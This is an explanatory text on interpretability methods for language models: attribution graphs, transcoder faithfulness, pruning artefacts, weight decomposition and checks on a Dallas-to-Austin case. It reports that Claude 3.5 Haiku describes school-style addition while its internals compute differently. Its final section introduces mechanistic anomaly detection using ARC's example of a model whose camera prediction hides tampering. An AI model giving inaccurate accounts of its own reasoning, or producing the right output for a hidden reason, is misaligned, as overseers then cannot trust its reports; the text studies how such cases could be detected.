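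The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths from the output of $s$ to the input of $t$, either directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. One backward pass from each target gives all the edges into it.

The small graph below uses invented numbers. "Say Austin" stands for a feature that raises the score of the word "Austin".

| Edge | Activation × weight | Contribution |
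|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Texas → say Austin | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dallas → say Austin | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Capital → say Austin | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

Texas has no other inputs, so its activation is 1.0. "Say Austin" receives 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, of which 40% comes through Texas, 27% directly from Dallas and 33% from "capital". The route through Texas and the direct route from Dallas therefore both contribute to "say Austin".

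Suppose the model answers "Austin" whenever this feature stays above 0.8. Removing Texas leaves 0.9, removing the direct edge leaves 1.1, and removing both leaves 0.5, so either route alone is enough to produce that answer. Patching one route at a time would miss both because the answer wouldn't change. The graph shows both routes, but their shares alone don't show that either is enough, because that depends on the threshold.

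### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the investigator keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

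In the small graph, Dallas has a direct influence of 0.27 on "say Austin" and an influence of 0.40 through Texas, for a total of 0.67. Because the method uses absolute values, a feature that strongly opposes "Austin" also counts as influential. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

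Several of the remaining features usually play similar roles. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, though only the word's initial D mattered. The investigator labels features based on the texts that activate them and the words they promote, and combines similar ones into a group called a supernode. This step relies on judgement and can hide differences between features with similar labels.

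The last step is to change the features in one group in the original model and check whether the rest of the graph and the output respond as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during these tests too, so if the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, suppressing Dallas is almost bound to weaken Texas. Effects further along the path, especially on the answer, are better evidence that the graph is right. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, which goes further than removing them. A large effect may therefore overstate how much a feature contributed in the ordinary run.

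### The Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One path ran from Dallas features to Texas features and then to "say Austin". Another ran from the word "capital" to features that promote capitals in general, and then to "say Austin". Direct positive edges also ran from Dallas features to "Austin" features, a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

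The researchers fixed the features' labels and groups before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the general "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals. These results support the division between identifying the place and setting the kind of answer. But suppressing the Dallas features doesn't separate the two routes to "Austin", because both start from those features.

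Replacing the state tests whether the model relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct association, it should have kept answering "Austin", because the prompt still named Dallas. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked, but in some cases the new features had to be activated more strongly.

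This is good evidence that the path through the state was real and could override the shortcut. It doesn't measure how much each route contributed in the ordinary run, partly because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California. The most accurate conclusion is that the model used the two-step route, with some support from the shortcut.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has parallel routes, but here they compute different parts of the answer. One route estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for that combination, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

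Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing parts of the graph. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results are good evidence that the two routes are separate, but not for this explanation of the exact wrong digits.

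When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from human explanations in its training data, but learned to do addition separately. An investigator shouldn't accept a model's description of its method as evidence of how it reached the answer.

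A simple argument shows why features for combinations such as "6 and 9" are needed. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough. Let $f(x, y)$ be the total for the numbers $x$ and $y$, made up of one part that depends on $x$ and another that depends on $y$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both pairs on the left. But then at least one pair on the right would also activate it, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. So no single feature can compute the exact sum directly from the two numbers, and the transcoder needs an intermediate layer of combinations.

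These features work like a memorised table, but the model uses the table in many contexts, so a memorised step can be part of a computation that generalises to new cases. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model had to add 36 and 59 to predict 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

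### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

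For the same prompt, single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. They also tend to produce longer paths, because many layers contain similar features that reinforce one another. On an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the average path was 3.7 steps long with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

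Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A clear graph can therefore be useful evidence of how the model reached an answer, but an unclear one is little help in judging whether the model took a shortcut.

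### What the graph leaves out

A graph shows what information moved between positions but not why an attention head attended to a particular position, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to an edge from the earlier "Sally". The graph omits the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

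The graph also omits inactive features, though their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. On the Dallas prompt, features that would have favoured Houston could likewise have been suppressed, and the graph would not show them.

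Error nodes can also hide the mechanism completely. When a user asked in scrambled spelling for malicious code, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Finally, features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two graphs that share few features may therefore still show the same route.

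### Explaining where attention looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before softmax, the score that a head gives to one position when looking from another is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is looking, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it may look at, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix specific to that head. If each stream is a sum of features, plus a constant and an error, the score splits into one term for every pair of parts. The investigator can then list the pairs that raised or lowered the score most. A second calculation gives each head's share of every edge in the graph.

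That second calculation is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers instead broke down the residual stream at every layer using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features but don't imitate an MLP. This limits each edge to one layer. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may describe only the immediate neighbourhood of that prompt.

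In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads matched features for an expected name with features marking "Sally" as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model gave generic aunts' names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid part of the process.

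Another example shows why an investigator's list of rival routes may be incomplete. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded when the stated colour fitted the object, and others when it didn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without computing the sum first.

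The extension explains individual attention scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, in which positions compete with one another. A head may attend to Dallas partly because nothing else in the prompt scored highly, and the investigator has to check this by hand.

Another option is to train the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects in the modified model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The modified model is easier to study, but it may not use the same mechanism that produced the original model's answer.

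### Open replications and tools

Several groups have since reimplemented the method for public models. In a joint report from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe two open libraries, Circuit Tracer and Attribute. Anyone can draw graphs on the website Neuronpedia without setting up hardware. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the report.

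The Dallas case was replicated in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. On "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and its graph also had paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Because two quite different models showed the same mixture of routes, the shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less likely to be a quirk of one transcoder, although both graphs could share a weakness of the method.

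The joint report also warns that a graph records a single run, not a general algorithm. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Transcoders may also split smooth structures into separate pieces. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, while graphs of the same task show tables of combinations. It's unclear how much the "6 and 9" feature reflects the model's own method and how much it reflects the way transcoders divide things up.

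Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for this training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids the training by using the model's own neurons. It uses linear approximations only when tracing effects backwards, so the forward run is still that of the original model. This removes transcoder errors, but the investigator must again interpret single neurons.

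### Labelling graphs automatically

Labelling and grouping the features of one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five texts that activated it, and then to sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 15 graphs that people had already labelled, another model could match features and texts to the automatic groups about as well as to the human groups, or better.

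The researchers also tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The system found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two, and the graph for the last question had no relevant features. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely and strengthening it made the right answer more likely, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

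A Texas group will almost always appear in the graph for a question like this, even when the model answers incorrectly. Its presence therefore does little to distinguish the routes, and the investigator has to look at how strongly it contributes to the answer. The labelling model also received the original question, which may have biased its labels toward the missing state. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the separate routes.

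In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) label features by their behaviour on related prompts. For the Dallas question, one of these prompts was "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on the original prompt. On the other prompts, it was active on various small words just before "capital", so its real role was to promote that word.

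They tested their labels by swapping features between states in Gemma 2 2B while allowing attention patterns to change. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, they tried to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with human-made groups. Changing the same number of random features never worked, and changing the most influential features regardless of label worked for at most 6 states. Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. They succeeded 77.8% of the time on a set of questions about books, but only 18.9% on a set about painters.

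These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features and searched for a strength that worked. Many of the combinations also changed the capital features. A success therefore supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the model used the state to find the capital. To show that, the investigator would have to change only the state features.

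*ADAG* (2026) groups components by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect. A model then writes several descriptions of each group, and the method keeps the one that best predicts the group's effects.

### Which features change the answer

Two features with almost identical labels can have very different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a model naming the colour of grass. Two of its active features responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature mostly fed later features for colour codes, such as those in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

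The researchers then checked whether a feature's later connections help predict its effect. They ranked the connections by strength and by how often the connected features were active together. They assembled 10 sets of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. In each set, only one feature changed the answer when suppressed. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only texts that activated the features. Adding the words the features promoted and their later connections improved the score to 0.355.

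That is a modest gain on a very small test, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. The poor starting score matters more here, because the usual way of labelling features was barely better than chance at picking out the feature that affected the answer. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found on the Dallas prompt responds mainly to text about the state's law and government. An investigator who finds such a feature should follow its edges and suppress it separately before counting it as part of the route to "Austin".

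## Checking that the graph shows the model's own steps

The transcoder behind an attribution graph can match the model's outputs without taking the same steps, much as two programs can sort a list by different algorithms. *How far can observation take us* calls part of a network observationally faithful if its output matches the whole network's on every input in some set. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the same steps.

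The difference matters here because calling a mechanism "shallow" or "general" is a claim about its steps. Suppose the model gets from Dallas to "Austin" through Texas, but the transcoder has learned a direct link between the two. The graph will then show a memorised pair, and the investigator will wrongly call the mechanism shallow. A transcoder could also add a Texas step that the model never used. Comparing outputs won't reveal either error, because the error nodes make the graph's output match the model's.

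Chris Olah of Anthropic points out that a transcoder is less likely to use different steps from the model's because it has to predict the output of every layer as well as the final answer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. But Olah's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) also shows that a transcoder can compute a single layer's output differently from the model.

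### A memorising feature that the model doesn't have

Olah's model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. It does this with two ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the same two features for each position in the list, so it is faithful to the model.

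Olah then changed the data but not the model. In about 5% of the examples, the input was now the same list, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$. The transcoder learned an extra feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. When the input is $p$, the sum is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs $p$, the right answer. When the input contains a single 1, the sum is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The feature therefore activates on one particular list and outputs a stored answer. The model has no such mechanism, since it processes $p$ like any other list.

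A memorising feature forms only if the training data repeats an example and training penalises active features. The penalty favours memorisation because the ordinary solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorising solution needs only one. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

Web text is very repetitive, and it probably repeats sentences about Austin and Texas. A feature that links Dallas directly to "Austin" might therefore reflect something the model memorised, or something only the transcoder memorised.

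### Matching rates of change

The memorising feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. If the first number rises by 0.1, only the first output of the model rises, but all three outputs of the memorising feature do. Their Jacobians, the tables of these rates of change, look like this for the first three positions:

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorising}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

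Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In this example the penalty is 6. Computing the full tables would take too much computation for a real model, so the method compares how the model and the transcoder respond to small random changes, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the first three positions were still slightly inaccurate.

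Olah describes two problems with this remedy. A transcoder can get around the penalty through features that have large weights but are barely active, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, activating the concept has a slight effect on whatever else those neurons represent, and a good explanation should leave out these side effects. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

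Later evidence suggests that the worry applies to real transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features were near copies of single MLP neurons, and in the late layers of Gemma 3 these accounted for 58–83% of feature activations, depending on model size. These features matched the model's Jacobian well and tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The remaining features did much worse on both tests, though they captured some concepts that no single neuron did, such as particular two-word phrases. If the verdict depends on a Texas feature that isn't a near copy of a neuron, the investigator should check whether a second transcoder also finds it.

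A transcoder can reproduce outputs almost perfectly while recovering the mechanism only roughly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows this in a model whose true components are known. Its transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with a similarity of 0.465.

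### When a transcoder skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small network that the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

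$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If c is false and d is true, $h$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. The four values add up to 2, so $i$ is 1 and the whole expression is true. If c and d are equal instead, $g$ and $h$ are both 0, the total is 1, and $i$ is 0.

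The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it became a lookup table from inputs to answers, reproducing both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. One version used eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected inputs that make one of the XORs false.

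In the network itself, the second layer needs the results from the first, and cutting the connection between them breaks the network. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

The sparsity penalty explains the difference. For a cross-layer transcoder, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty widens this gap because it caps the penalty on any single feature. The penalty is therefore lower when an active early feature supplies a later result than when a later layer has its own feature for the intermediate step.

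One possible fix is to add up the lengths for each layer separately. The researchers hadn't tried it, but a commenter who had trained transcoders that way on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

The researchers also looked for the same bias in real language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small under similar conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they drew graphs for 45 or 60 prompts (their account gives both numbers) and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next word. Nearly all of these came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but they were spread fairly evenly over the model with single-layer transcoders.

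This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in either model, but it affects how to read the Dallas graph. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder and still found Texas features, so the transcoder hadn't skipped that step entirely. However, this bias could have produced the direct edges from Dallas to "Austin". The path through Texas, which the researchers also tested by swapping in California, is therefore better supported than the direct path.

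### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder can lead to opposite conclusions about the same output. For example, Gemma 2 2B predicts the last word of "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", a phrase from the MIT licence (a common free software licence), with a probability of almost 100%.

In the graph from single-layer transcoders, two groups of features lead to this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". It responds to the phrase "and/or" and to the software licence context. Some words in the licence also link to it directly, and these links may be the memorised part. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar plus a small memorised correction.

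The graph from the cross-layer transcoder also has a feature for "sell" and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual words or are almost always active. The graph has no group of features for present-tense verbs, and according to it, the model simply recites the licence.

The researchers tested whether the verb features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

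This is good evidence that Gemma has a direction for present-tense verbs that can affect its output in many contexts. It is weaker evidence about how Gemma completes the real licence, because steering a feature can change an answer that didn't depend on that feature. The researchers acknowledge that neither account is known to be right. Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the intermediate steps are artefacts of the single-layer transcoders.

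One reader of the study wanted evidence that the toy transcoder and the network give different outputs on new inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, and cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that two models could multiply by different methods and still give the same output for every input, so faithfulness requires more than good predictions.

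If two methods always give the same answer, mistaking one for the other won't make a shallow method look general. But a lookup table covering every city in the training data could match the two-step computation on all those cities, and their answers would differ only if someone changed the stored fact about the capital of Texas. To rule out such a table, the investigator has to change intermediate facts as well as inputs.

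Another reader suggested that the transcoder had merely missed a feature in the licence case. Lange agreed that it had, but argued that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic.

### Readable circuits that are wrong

Pruning, like transcoders, can produce misleading circuits. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them, removing as many parts as possible while keeping good performance on a narrow task. The small circuits that remained were easy to read. A later replication also found readable circuits, but several of them didn't match what the unpruned models were doing.

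One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he", and a circuit of about 10 units was enough to do it. The replication then tried a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The original model would not be expected to behave this way, so pruning can create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

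In another task, the prompts mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so the model could get the right answer either by matching the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both people had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in these cases. Someone who studied only such a circuit would conclude that the model used the shallow second method, when pruning had introduced it.

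These errors can arise when the effects of removing different parts cancel. Suppose one part raises the score of the right answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a pruning method may discard both as irrelevant, although removing either alone would change the score by 3. A large model has many such combinations that pruning could remove. Pruning also shrinks the residual stream, and the final rescaling step then amplifies whatever is left. Fixing the rescaling at its original values made the circuits larger, but improved their behaviour on new prompts in only one of the two models tested.

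Attribution graphs may suffer less from this problem, because their pruning doesn't directly search for a set of parts that gives the right answer.

### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a mechanism they already understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that promote two-digit numbers above the last two digits of the starting year and suppress those below them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and drawing a graph for this prompt.

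The graph contained relevant features, including several that were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. But they didn't closely match the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active between opposites, as in "pros and cons".

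Narrow features like the one for 11 look like entries in a lookup table, so this graph could make a fairly general mechanism look memorised. The features may look narrow partly because Goodfire chose them using a single prompt, which favours features specific to 1711. Texts that activated the feature for 11 also contained many other numbers, so it may be broader than its effect on this task suggests. Investigators should test a narrow feature on related inputs before treating it as evidence of memorisation.

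### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute for the MLPs. It splits the model's own weights into pieces and asks which of them one input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $V_c$ its input contains and adds that amount of $U_c$. If the input contains 2 units of $V_c$, the piece adds $2U_c$. The pieces plus a leftover term sum exactly to the original weights.

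A second network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by some number between $g_c$ and 1 and checks that the model's output barely changes. A piece with a $g_c$ of 1 must be kept in full, while a piece with a $g_c$ of 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed, in any combination with the others. During training, an adversarial optimiser searches for the combinations that change the output most.

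The adversary is there to stop the method from creating a lookup table, in which a separate piece for every training example stores the right output for that example alone. If the method used only the relevant piece each time, it would reproduce the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. The adversary can switch the other pieces back on, and their stored outputs would then make the answer wrong. It also detects parts whose effects cancel, because it can remove one and keep the other.

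Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in the text. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction once without an adversary and once with one. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set of pieces kept in place.

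| How the other pieces were treated | 6 pieces, found without an adversary | 150 pieces, found with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by amounts chosen to do damage | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to understand. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. They are enough to produce "her", and they also form the core of the larger graph. But they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, which the full model has to do. A short path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" could likewise be real but only a small part of what produced the answer.

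The 150 pieces aren't a complete account either, since the adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443. On ordinary text, the whole decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the adversary's search fairly well but failed badly at 160. The researchers don't aim for complete resistance, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in pieces that hardly matter. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

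Scale is another limit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that on larger models, the method's pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing the model.

Explaining a single output may not require decomposing the whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the pieces needed for chosen prompts and leave the rest of the weights in one large remainder. They also train on ordinary text so that the pieces don't interfere with other inputs. Their prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd".

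In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small, the method found 248 pieces. Some mattered for only one of the prompts, and removing these erased that completion with almost no effect on other text. The researchers then swapped what the pieces wrote within each of two pairs, leaving what they read unchanged, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is strong evidence that the pieces belong to the model's own mechanism, because the training hadn't optimised for such swaps and the researchers tried only these two pairs.

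The main difficulty for the Dallas prompt is redundancy. If the path through Texas and the direct association can each produce "Austin" alone, the method may keep one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this question is far from settled. Their prompts were also short memorised sequences, which are easier to isolate than a two-step computation.

### Checks on a particular graph

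An investigator can begin by redrawing the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt with the other kind of transcoder. If Texas appears with single-layer transcoders but not with a cross-layer one, the cross-layer transcoder may have skipped that step. A large surplus of active features in the first layers also suggests skipping. Agreement between the two graphs is reassuring but not conclusive, because both kinds of transcoder are trained on repeated text with a sparsity penalty and could learn the same memorising feature even if the model has no such feature.

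The next check uses path patching in the original model to stop later layers from reading Texas after the early layers have computed it. If the early layers add to the score of "Austin" directly, this should have little effect. If a later layer uses Texas to find the capital, the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" should fall. Even then, a direct association could keep "Austin" as the top prediction, so it is also worth replacing Texas with California in what the later layers read.

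The investigator should then compare the original model with the replacement model, without error nodes, on unusual inputs. In the XOR network, setting a to 1, b to −1, c to 0.75 and d to −0.75 gives an output of 0.5, and a lookup table built from the 16 standard inputs need not give the same result. For the Dallas prompt, the unusual inputs can be little-known cities such as Muleshoe. If the original model gets these right and the replacement model doesn't, the transcoder may have memorised input-output pairs where the original model computes the answer. The transcoder may also be inaccurate on rare names, so the investigator should check whether the replacement model can still name the state when prompted for the state alone.

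Last, the investigator checks how much of the input to the Texas and "say Austin" features comes from error nodes, especially at the position of "Dallas". The investigator can also replace an error node's value with its value from the Oakland prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Sacramento", the error node contains information about the city, the state or the capital, and part of the route is missing from the graph.

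## Comparing the case with inputs whose route is trusted

A complete account of how a model reached "Austin" is hard to obtain and check. Sometimes it's enough to know whether the model handled the Dallas prompt the same way as a trusted set, meaning prompts whose route the investigator already trusts. This set might contain questions about cities for which earlier tests, such as swapping one state for another, indicated that the model goes through the state. If the model handled the Dallas prompt the same way, it probably went through Texas. Otherwise, the investigator has a reason to look more closely.

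Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) described it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") uses the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted cases, the model predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond is still there. In a new case, it might predict the same image because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The aim is to detect that the reason is different even though the output is the same.

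This comparison looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model can handle a strange prompt in its usual way or a familiar prompt in an unusual way. ARC lists several language model outputs that can have two causes. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model hasn't stored the right one or because it represents the character as ignorant.

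### Two ways to pass the same test

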